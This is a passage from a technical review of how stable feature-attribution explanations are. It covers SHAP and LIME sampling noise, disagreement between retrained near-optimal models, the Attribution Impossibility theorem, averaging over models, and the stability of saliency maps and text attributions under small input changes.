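Analysts can also report the noise that remains. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduces Bayesian versions of Kernel SHAP and LIME, another attribution method. These versions estimate how many samples the analyst needs and give each score a credible interval, a range that contains the score with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software package *shapr* (2025) adds combinations of columns in batches until the estimated variance of the scores is small enough.

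An interval reflects only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation. One calculated by resampling combinations of columns can be very narrow even if a new background would move the score well outside it. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates intervals for how far the scores could move if a few more cases of unknown class were added to the tree's data. Alice could not use such an interval to tell whether a second run of SHAP would give her the same reasons.

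*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests of whether a ranking is reliable, which intervals for individual scores don't directly show. The first test compares the top-ranked column with every column below it, allowing for the possibility that the column came top partly by luck. If it passes, the test moves on to the second-ranked column, and so on until a column fails. The ranks that pass are all correct with a probability of at least 1 − α, where the analyst chooses α. Another version tests only whether the right columns are in the top k, in any order.

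Goldwasser and Hooker checked the tests on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 SHAP runs per input. The error rate never exceeded α, but the tests often verified very few ranks. On German Credit with α = 0.05, the median number of verified ranks was one, and for over a quarter of inputs the test could not verify even the top column.

Near-ties are expensive to resolve. If σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of single samples for two columns, the number of samples needed for each is roughly

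n = (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) × [z / (φᵢ − φⱼ)]²

where z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. With standard deviations of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 between the scores takes about 770 samples per column. A gap of 0.005, the difference between Alice's median scores for savings and checking account, takes about 3,070. If two columns are exactly tied, no number of samples will separate them.

Goldwasser and Hooker therefore built two algorithms. StableSHAP concentrates its samples on columns whose order is still unclear, and SPRT-SHAP repeats a stricter test as samples accumulate. In nine of ten settings, SPRT-SHAP could not verify the full order of the top five columns for all 30 inputs, but it could verify which five belonged there. This weaker result is often enough for an auditor, because a claim that savings were among the main reasons doesn't depend on whether they ranked first or second. *SHAP@k* (2023) relaxes the requirement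 further by accepting a column that falls just short of the true top k.

These tests also account only for the sampling variation they measure. If the analyst runs one on a fixed background of 100 rows, a verified ranking is correct for those rows, but a new background may still change it.

### LIME and RoSHAP

LIME's scores also vary between runs. The method creates random variations of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a linear one whose coefficients serve as the scores. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) traces the differences between runs to these variations, which LIME generates anew each time. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset and found that the top five features varied. It proposes adding variations until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable.

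In one comparison in *ITL-LIME* (2025), repeated runs had a Jaccard index of 0.79 for standard LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME, and 1 for ITL-LIME, which uses real cases instead of random variations. As with K-Means, perfect agreement shows only that little or no randomness is left. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes a trade-off in which linear models give very stable but overly simple explanations, while more flexible ones match the model being explained better but vary more between runs.

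SHAP tends to be more stable than LIME under similar settings. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They measured how many of the top-ranked features had clearly separate score distributions. For random forests on a heart-disease dataset, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 36%. On two other datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. Conti and colleagues used the same background data for both methods, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew a new background for every run. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

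Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability into the score itself. They repeatedly resample the training data, refit the model and add up each feature's absolute SHAP scores over the cases left out of the sample. The final score is

(1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the feature contributes nothing, m is its median total in the other refits, and s is the standard deviation of its totals. In a simulation with 10 informative features among 1,000, a single SHAP analysis gave the most informative feature a score of zero and ranked it 669th. RoSHAP ranked it first after 1,000 refits and second after only 10.

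RoSHAP can rank a weaker feature above a stronger one when the weaker one varies less. A feature with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32, while one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. This is useful for choosing which genes to study further, one of the uses Xiang and colleagues have in mind. It is less useful for explaining why Alice was refused, because RoSHAP ranks features over many cases and many refitted models, and her refusal came from only one of those models.

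## Feature attributions in retrained models

Using more samples to estimate SHAP values reduces the noise in explanations of one model, but a retrained model can be just as accurate and have different true SHAP values.

### Why correlated inputs share credit differently

A model is near-optimal if its error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error that models of its type achieve. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. This often happens because two inputs carry much the same information, so a model can rely on either.

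Suppose the best linear model of borrowers' losses gives debt and loan size a weight of 0.2 each, after rescaling both columns to a variance of 1. Moving an amount δ of weight from loan size to debt raises the mean squared error by

2δ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the columns. With δ = 0.1, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1, and debt gets three times as much credit as loan size for a borrower equally far above average on both. The error rises by 0.02 if the columns are uncorrelated, but by only 0.002 if ρ = 0.9. Moving the weight the other way costs the same and makes loan size the main reason.

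Training data often isn't enough to determine the right way to split weight between two correlated columns. With 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, the gap between the two fitted weights would typically vary by about 0.14 from one dataset to the next, compared with 0.045 if the columns were uncorrelated.

The ranking of two highly correlated features is unstable only if they also matter about equally. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast-cancer dataset and ranked the features by their mean absolute SHAP values. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, changed order in 48% of pairs of models. Average area and average concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a dataset of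 32,581 Lending Club loans, none of the correlated pairs changed order.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features can't have three desirable properties at once if near-optimal models disagree about a pair. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives it the higher attribution. It is stable, in their sense, if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties. The proof takes four lines:

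1. There are two near-optimal models, A and B. Model A gives debt the higher attribution, and model B gives loan size the higher attribution.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is debt (if not, exchange A and B).
3. A stable ranking then puts debt first for both models.
4. A ranking faithful to model B has to put loan size first, which is a contradiction.

The proof applies to any attribution method, not only SHAP. Its main premise is that retrained models can rank two features in opposite orders. The conclusion follows because one fixed ranking can't match both models. Caraker and colleagues justify the premise by symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the two features' attributions swapped. If the training procedure also has no built-in preference between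 them, each order comes up half the time, so two retrained models disagree with a probability of 1/2.

This symmetry argument would also work for uncorrelated features. Correlation matters because it lets features of only roughly equal importance swap ranks too. The simulations don't make clear how close in importance the features must be. With ρ = 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

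Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The impossibility result assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. Their numerical results also need modelling axioms, such as the assumption that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of tree splits that use it. The check confirms that the results follow from the axioms, but not that real models obey them. Proportionality would make the ratio of attribution to splits constant, but on the breast-cancer data the ratio's standard deviation was about 35% of its mean for trees with a single split and 66% for trees six levels deep.

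### How lopsided a boosted model should be

One of the numerical results concerns boosting, which adds trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier ones left. If the first tree splits on debt, it also removes much of the signal that loan size shares with debt, so later trees have less reason to use loan size. For T trees, the axioms give the first feature T/(2 − ρ²) splits and its correlated partner (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). The ratio of their attributions is therefore

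1 / (1 − ρ²)

With 100 trees and ρ = 0.8, debt would get about 74 splits and loan size 26, a ratio of 2.8. With ρ = 0.9, debt would get about 84 and loan size 16, a ratio of 5.3. Training with another seed could reverse the counts.

Real boosted trees are much less lopsided at high correlations. Caraker and colleagues measured the ratio of splits in simulated data, with 30 seeds for each setting:

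| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Trees 3 levels deep | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees 6 levels deep | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Trees 10 levels deep | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

Part of the reason is that a single split captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² in the formula gives a ratio of 1.9 at ρ = 0.9, close to the result for one-split trees. But it gives only 1.06 at ρ = 0.3, where trees six levels deep had 1.65. In deeper trees, most of the imbalance seems to have little to do with correlation, so the formula is a poor way to estimate how far a real model's ranking might shift.

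Other types of model should behave differently. Lasso regression tends to keep one of several correlated features and give the rest a weight of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Random forests train their trees independently, so the credit should even out between correlated features as the number of trees grows.

### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, changing the seed each time. They looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. At that threshold, at least 27% of pairs of models disagree. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one unstable pair.

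By this definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56–77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. The researchers also tried other tree depths and learning rates on eight of the datasets, and four to six of the eight were unstable under each setting.

Twenty models are too few to detect mild instability reliably. If 10% of all possible retrained models would reverse a pair, the test detects the instability only 32% of the time. That rate rises to 60% if the share is 15%, and to 79% if it is 20%. Caraker and colleagues therefore call 68% a conservative lower bound.

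But the test can also produce false alarms. If only 5% of models would reverse a pair, the test still counts that pair as unstable 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why nearly all the larger datasets were unstable, and it means that 68% isn't a strict lower bound. The top feature also didn't necessarily change in 68% of datasets, because an unstable pair can be anywhere in the ranking.

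### Same decision, different reasons

A lender could also have chosen a different type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three seeds each. It compared SHAP rankings only for cases where all five models made the same prediction, giving 93,510 comparisons. It measured agreement with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

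In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Part of the difference comes from what the models can represent. In a linear model, the credit for a person's education depends only on the weight on education and how far that person's education is from the average. A tree-based model can also learn that education raises income more for people with experience, and the attribution method then divides that joint effect between the two features.

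Changing the model type can bring a sensitive attribute into the explanation. For 200 people in the Adult dataset, which records incomes and personal details from a US census, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction about whether each person earned over $50,000. The top three features in the explanations were mostly marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. The top three differed for 99.5% of the people.

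These models gave the same yes-or-no answer, but one could put the probability at 0.55 and the other at 0.95. SHAP explains how far the score is from average, so such a difference can affect the attributions. The logistic regression was also about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost on average. Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP values exactly for the trees but estimated them by sampling for the regression, so some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method.

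A second experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Feature attributions from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those from a neural network and a tree-based model. Sticking with neural networks therefore does little to keep attributions consistent.

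Thackshanaramana puts more weight on an experiment in which XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But Caraker and colleagues found that the seed has no effect on XGBoost unless the analyst turns on row or column sampling, which is off by default. The experiment may therefore have compared each model with an identical copy, which would explain the perfect correlation.

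#### Clusters of explanations

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) looked for patterns in how explanations differ between retrained neural networks. The study split the Adult data into training and test sets in five ways and trained 200 networks on each split, changing only the seed. The seed controlled the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Bensmail averaged each network's SHAP scores over cases with a predicted probability near 0.5, then used a clustering algorithm to group networks with similar explanations.

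The networks fell into two clusters in all five divisions, with roughly 34–41% of them in the smaller one. Average accuracy was between 85.2% and 85.5% and hardly varied from run to run. Two networks from different clusters both gave one test case a probability of 0.500, differing by only 0.0001. In one, capital gains counted strongly against a high income, while in the other they had little effect. Because the probabilities nearly matched, and not just the yes-or-no answers, different predictions cannot explain this difference.

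The clusters may not be separate ways of solving the task. Bensmail also found two clusters for logistic regression on the breast-cancer data when the strength of the penalty on large weights varied, but those explanations changed smoothly with the penalty, so the clustering algorithm had split a continuous range in two.

Neural networks trained on the breast-cancer data formed a single cluster. In another study, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the same dataset and found that 380 of the 435 pairs of features (87%) had unstable orders. These results can both hold because the studies measured different things. Explanations can be similar overall even if many features of nearly equal importance change places.

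SHAP's sampling noise accounts for little of that 87%. When Caraker and colleagues ran SHAP 20 times on one of the networks, drawing 50 new background rows each time, only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable. The dataset is small (569 cases), so the result fits the finding by Hwang and colleagues that retraining changes explanations more than SHAP's sampling does on small datasets.

#### Which random choices matter

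In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied how three sources of randomness in training affect a neural network's feature attributions. They trained sets of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only the dropout pattern varied, plus a set in which all three did. They then took pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class and measured the overlap between their most important features, as identified by four attribution methods.

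On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap most. Changing all three sources of variation at once had a similar effect, which suggests that the starting weights cause most of the disagreement in ordinary retraining. On two image datasets, the three sources had much more similar effects. Apicella and colleagues used a different network design for images, so they couldn't tell whether the data or the design was responsible.

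On the tabular data, changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks, because accuracy varied more, but the explanations of those networks differed the most. A large number of near-optimal models was therefore not a sign of unstable explanations.

#### Language models and new data

There is less evidence for language models. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts, using 2,000 examples and five seeds. They ranked words by the model's attention to each one, a rougher measure than SHAP. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, and the rankings for whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.96. One of the five models ordered "not" and "bad" differently from the other four, so 40% of pairs of models disagreed.

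Adding random noise directly to the model's attention weights made 88% of pairs unstable, but the noise was about 20 times as large as the changes from training. So the 14.5% figure better reflects what happens when a developer retrains a model with a new seed.

Explanations can change when the training data changes, even if the seed stays fixed. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on different random 80% samples of the breast-cancer data, with the same seed and no random sampling inside XGBoost. The order of the two features was unstable in 45 pairs, compared with 67 when the data stayed the same and the seed changed. All of these samples came from one population. If a lender updates its model after its customers have changed, different relationships in the data may also change the explanation.

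### Averaging over models

One response is to explain many retrained models and average the results. In DASH, Caraker and colleagues' version, the analyst trains M models with different seeds, calculates each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. The model in use stays the same, and the others serve only to produce the explanation.

Let Δ be the true average difference between two features' attributions across retrained models, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging M models divides the standard deviation by √M. If the differences are roughly normal, the average puts the features in the wrong order with a probability of Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping that probability at or below 5% takes

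M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

where 2.71 is 1.645², the square of the normal cut-off for 5%. If Δ is half of σ, a single model gives the wrong order 31% of the time, and the formula gives 2.71/0.25 = 10.8, or 11 models.

Two auditors who each average 11 models would still disagree about 9% of the time, because either average could be wrong. To reduce this to 5%, each auditor would need to average 16 models, because the constant rises from 2.71 to about 3.8.

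The number of models needed rises quickly as the features' attributions get closer. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. Averages of 25 models disagreed on the order of these two features 30% of the time. The study reports no disagreement for averages of 50, but it had only 50 models, so it was probably comparing one average with itself. The formula gives a 14% chance that an average of 50 models puts the two features in the wrong order.

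If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank one above the other reliably. A stable ranking must then leave them tied, so it is no longer complete. In practice, two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. With only five models, the result can also fall below 1.96 because the sample is too small to detect a real difference.

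Averaging more SHAP runs on a single model does not stabilize feature rankings as well as averaging across retrained models. In simulated data with ρ = 0.9, correlated features changed order 18.7% of the time between single models and 18.8% of the time when the analysts resampled the SHAP calculation. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7%. Another method, which left features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped, reduced it to 3.1% but ordered only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

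An average can also describe a model that doesn't exist. Suppose half of a lender's retrained models give debt a score of 0.4 and loan size 0, while the other half do the reverse. Both features average 0.2, which suggests that the models use them equally, although none does. Bensmail calls this a "ghost explanation" and recommends reporting each cluster and how often it occurs. Checking for clusters before averaging is sensible, even if some turn out to be parts of a continuous range.

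Earlier researchers proposed other ways to deal with many near-optimal models. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici suggested reporting each feature's lowest and highest importance across these models. In the example with two weights, debt would get a range from 0.1 to 0.3 if those were the limits. Laberge and colleagues (2023) kept only the orderings on which the near-optimal models agree and left the other pairs unranked. The selective ensembles of Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) also change the decisions, because several models vote and the system gives no answer if the majority is not statistically clear.

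### When one frozen model is enough

Explanations of retrained models can differ and all be correct. If model A refused Alice a loan mainly because of her debt, that explanation is correct even if model B would have refused her because of the loan's size. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP can explain each model correctly. An auditor of one frozen model might therefore see no reason to study the others.

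That is reasonable when the audit claim concerns a past decision by a saved model, although SHAP's sampling noise remains. The theorem by Caraker and colleagues that some fairness audits amount to a coin flip doesn't apply to such claims, because it concerns the verdict on a newly trained model.

Relying on one saved model's attributions stops being reasonable when the claim is about more than that model. "Debt is the strongest predictor of default" is a claim about borrowers, and a near-optimal model that relies on loan size instead is evidence against it. Readers will usually take "This lender's system relies mainly on debt" to cover the next version too. Whether paying off debt before reapplying helps a refused applicant depends on the model in use when she reapplies. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the top reason for refusal varied across 25 retrained models for 43.2% of refused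 applicants.

The argument also fails if the auditor doesn't have the saved model and trains a copy from the lender's data and code. The copy may be a different near-optimal model, so a different explanation is not evidence that the lender's explanation was wrong. Saving the trained model is simpler than trying to recreate it. Recording one general seed may not be enough to recreate the original, and Apicella and colleagues recommend recording separate seeds for the starting weights, data order and dropout, together with the software and hardware.

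If the main reason a lender's model refuses applicants changes from debt to loan size after an update, the lender may have changed its policy, or the new seed may have produced another near-optimal model. Retraining the old version several times on its original data with different seeds would show how much change to expect from the seed alone.

Even for a frozen model, a faithful feature ranking can reflect differences that don't affect real decisions. Suppose a dataset lists savings in both euros and dollars at a fixed exchange rate. One model uses only the euro column, another uses only the dollar column, and both give every real applicant the same score. SHAP can still rank the columns differently for each model because it swaps columns separately, creating impossible applicants with €500 in one column and $3,000 in the other. Both rankings correctly describe what their models compute,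 but "savings were the main reason" is more useful and applies to both models. For groups of correlated features, Caraker and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the group's total attribution and stating that the order within the group is unstable.

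## Feature attributions for near-duplicate images and reworded text

A feature attribution can also change when the input changes slightly, even if the model stays the same. Two consecutive video frames may get the same label but different highlighted pixels, and a reworded complaint may keep its classification while different words seem to explain it. This matters for audits because a claim about a type of case has to hold for nearly identical cases.

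### Why a map can move when the prediction stays the same

The simplest feature attribution for an image is the gradient. It measures, for each pixel, how fast the class score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these values form an attribution map.

For a function f with one input, a small step δ changes the output by about f′(x)δ and the slope by about f″(x)δ, where the second derivative f″ measures curvature. If f bends sharply near x, the slope can change sign before the output has moved far enough to change the predicted class.

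Suppose a model reads the brightness x of a single pixel, measured from the average, and computes

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(300x)

The model predicts "cat" if the score is above −0.5. At x = 0, the score is 0 and the slope is 4. At x = 0.0105, the score is about 0.01, but the slope is −2. Both slopes are correct, and the model predicts "cat" by a wide margin at both points, yet extra brightness counts for "cat" in the first explanation and against it in the second.

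Many image networks compute functions made of straight pieces joined at corners. The curvature is zero within each piece, but the slope jumps at the corners, which has the same effect as curvature.

### Video frames, crops and repeat scans

In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) tested attribution maps on natural-looking near-duplicate images. They turned photographs into short videos by simulating camera movement and compared the maps for consecutive frames. They also cropped photographs to 75–90% of their original size, enlarged the crops, and compared the new maps with the matching part of the original maps. The table gives the average rank correlation between the compared maps for each of two networks, the convolutional ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/32.

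| Method | ResNet50, frames | ResNet50, crops | ViT-B/32, frames | ViT-B/32, crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The four CAM methods score the cells of a coarse grid near the end of the network, then enlarge the grid to fit the image. The grid is 7 × 7 for these two networks, so a slight camera movement barely changes what each cell contains. Guided backpropagation scores individual pixels using a modified gradient, and its maps were much less stable on ResNet50.

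Some of the drop for crops may be justified, since a crop removes part of the scene. The maps also explained the model's top class for the original image, and the experiment did not check whether it was still the top class after the image was changed. The most stable maps were not the most accurate. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM placed 30.5% of its total score on objects of the class it was explaining, compared with 20.3% for Layer-CAM.

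*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) separates comparisons by whether altering an image changes the model's prediction. If a flip, small rotation or change of brightness leaves the prediction the same, the attribution maps for the original and altered images should match, and their average similarity is the consistency c. If the prediction changes, the maps should differ, and their average dissimilarity is the sensitivity s. The combined score is 2cs/(c + s), so a method that produces the same map for every image scores zero. Grad-CAM did best overall. Convolutional networks had slightly more consistent CAM maps than transformers, but transformers had the higher combined score for every method because their maps changed more when the prediction did.

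*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) compared the regions that an attribution method highlighted in successive keyframes of real and fake videos. In the fake videos, the regions had an average Jaccard index of 0.82 for a network that examines single frames and 0.76 for one that examines movement between frames.

Chance can account for the second of these two similar figures, but not the first. The paper's "temporal consistency score" is, by its formula, the average share of the frame that the method highlights. This share was 86% for the movement network, and two random regions of that size would have an index of about 0.86/(2 − 0.86) ≈ 0.76. For the single-frame network, the share was 43%, which gives a chance index of 0.27. Its maps were therefore much more stable than chance, even though the keyframes may have differed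 more than consecutive frames do.

Repeat medical scans would be a particularly useful test, because the patient's condition is the same in both images. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* used several images of the same patient from one visit, for tasks such as grading knee arthritis and screening for cervical cancer. It tested whether the predictions repeated, but did not test the attribution maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) uses "repeatability" for the agreement between maps from two separately trained models on the same image. A supplier could quote either result without having shown that a second scan would give the same explanation.

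### Random noise and designed changes

Noise tests add small random changes to an input and measure how far the explanation moves. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, take the average distance Δ between the original explanation and those for the noisy copies, and convert it into a score:

1 / (1 + Δ)

This score depends on the scale of the attributions. If Δ is 1, the score is 0.5, but dividing every attribution by 100 would raise the score to 0.99. Attributions therefore need a common scale before anyone compares methods this way.

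The study reports widespread instability in gradient-based and Shapley-based methods. Statistical measures of how strongly each input is related to the output were more stable. But the paper acknowledges that two of these, mutual information and a related measure called HSIC, describe the whole dataset and do not explain single cases. Their stability for a single noisy case is therefore little evidence of how well they would explain it.

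Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, tested 12 attribution methods on five image networks. They made 100 noisy copies of each photograph and recorded whether each pixel ranked in the top K% of the attribution map. A pixel passed if statistical testing showed it would fall on the same side of the cut-off in more than 75% of noisy copies. On ResNet-18, almost no pixels passed for the plain gradient and several methods based on it. The best results came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

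The gradient became one of the most stable methods when applied to the network's final layer instead of the input pixels. But its maps were almost constant grid patterns that located the right object no better than chance.

The choice of K also affects how many pixels pass. If K is 5 and the maps are pure noise, a given pixel would still fall outside the top 5% in about 95% of the copies, well above the 75% needed. If K is 50, almost no pixels would pass with pure noise. A pass rate is therefore hard to judge without the rate expected by chance for the same K.

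Deliberately designed changes are a harsher test, because someone searches for the small alteration that changes the map most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that such alterations could change an image's attribution map without changing its predicted label. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the effect to the curvature of the network's function that same year. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it out, but some methods still gave different maps.

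These results show that gradient-based maps can fail badly in the worst case, but not how often they fail in normal use. The later tests suggest that this depends heavily on the method. Most CAM maps barely changed between simulated video frames, whereas gradient maps changed even under random noise. Changes designed to mislead are a concern for auditors mainly when someone who can alter the input has a reason to influence the explanation.

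### Reworded text

To compare explanations of two sentences, an analyst must match up their words. This is easy if the second sentence only replaces some words with synonyms. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats each synonym as identical to the word it replaced. A full paraphrase is harder to match. Between "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull", "film" matches "movie" and "bored" roughly matches "dull", but "found" has no counterpart. An analyst can add up the scores within matching phrases, or score larger blocks of text that remain identifiable after rewording.

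In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score blocks of text, such as the question and each supporting passage. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the text given to GPT-2 in 20 reading-comprehension examples, and compared explanations only when the model's output stayed the same. Removing one block at a time and measuring the effect gave an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for ranking blocks by the model's attention and 0.31 for the researchers' own method. These averages combine all three kinds of change, so they don't show the effect of paraphrasing alone.

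The highest figure is less impressive than it looks. In one example, the removal method gave the question 92% of the credit because GPT-2 cannot answer without it. If the question always ranks first, the ranking will be fairly stable but will show little about which passage the answer came from.

The researchers' own method credits a block of text only for information that the rest of the text does not provide. They argue that the method's low correlation is appropriate because credit should move away from repeated material. But they also prove that two blocks that are exact duplicates both get zero credit. If someone pasted in a second copy of the passage that contains the answer, neither copy would get credit, and an auditor could conclude that the model had ignored the passage.

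*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) studies how to identify which turns in a longer conversation are responsible for a chatbot's unsafe answer. Paraphrasing the user's turns lowered the F1 score for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9, but lowered the score for finding the right passages only from 91.4 to 88.0. F1 combines the share of selected items that were right with the share of right items found. These scores compare the attributions with labelled answers, so they don't directly measure stability. A method could select different turns after rewording and still have the same F1 score.

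*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found a smaller effect for BERT, an older language model, on a sentiment test. BERT's average stability score was 0.110 for the original sentences and 0.095 for paraphrases. But these averages don't show whether a given sentence and its paraphrase had similar explanations.

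### Smoothing and fidelity

One remedy for unstable gradient maps is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. In the one-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 gives a smoothed slope of

1 + 0.033 cos(300x)

The slope now stays between 0.97 and 1.03 for every input. The explanation is stable, but it no longer matches the true slopes of 4 and −2.

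Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove an upper limit on the distance between the smoothed and original maps that grows in proportion to σ. In their experiments on two image datasets, the distance itself grew steadily with σ. Their stability tests compared maps from networks trained on different data, rather than maps of similar images. For two ResNet50 networks, smoothing raised the structural similarity of gradient maps from 0.16 to 0.23 and doubled the overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.06 to 0.12. For Grad-CAM, which was already fairly smooth, structural similarity fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85.

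"Fidelity" in that study means closeness to the unsmoothed map, not faithfulness to the model. In the one-pixel example, the true slope at x = 0 predicts that raising x to 0.0105 will add 0.042 to the score, while the smoothed slope predicts 0.0108. The actual increase is 0.0104, so the smoothed slope is more faithful for a change of this size, though less faithful for much smaller ones. This may be why Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing often improved fidelity and stability together, since they measured fidelity by how well attributions predict changes in the output. A report that uses SmoothGrad should give σ, because it determines the size of change that the explanation describes.

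### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate gives a mathematical guarantee about stability, but different certificates cover different things. The noise test by Anani and colleagues also produces one. Every pixel that passes keeps its status, inside or outside the top K%, under any change to the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where τ is the pass mark and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. The guarantee has 99.9% confidence and includes designed changes, but it applies to the smoothed map of passing pixels, not to the original map.

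R limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, so 0.10 is very small for a whole photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value can move by only about 0.00026, less than a tenth of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel would usually change it far more. The certificate therefore covers tiny alterations but does not cover the changes between one video frame and the next, or between a scan and its repeat.

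Another kind of certificate concerns the features an explanation selects. Suppose a method selects 49 of an image's 196 patches, and the model gives the same label when it sees only those 49. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) ask whether the label stays the same when up to r of the hidden patches are restored. In one of their examples, the selected patches were enough for the model to recognize a sea turtle, but adding three more changed the label to coral reef.

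With 147 hidden patches, there are 529,544 ways to return up to three of them. Jin and colleagues test a random sample instead and estimate the share that preserve the label. To be within ε of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

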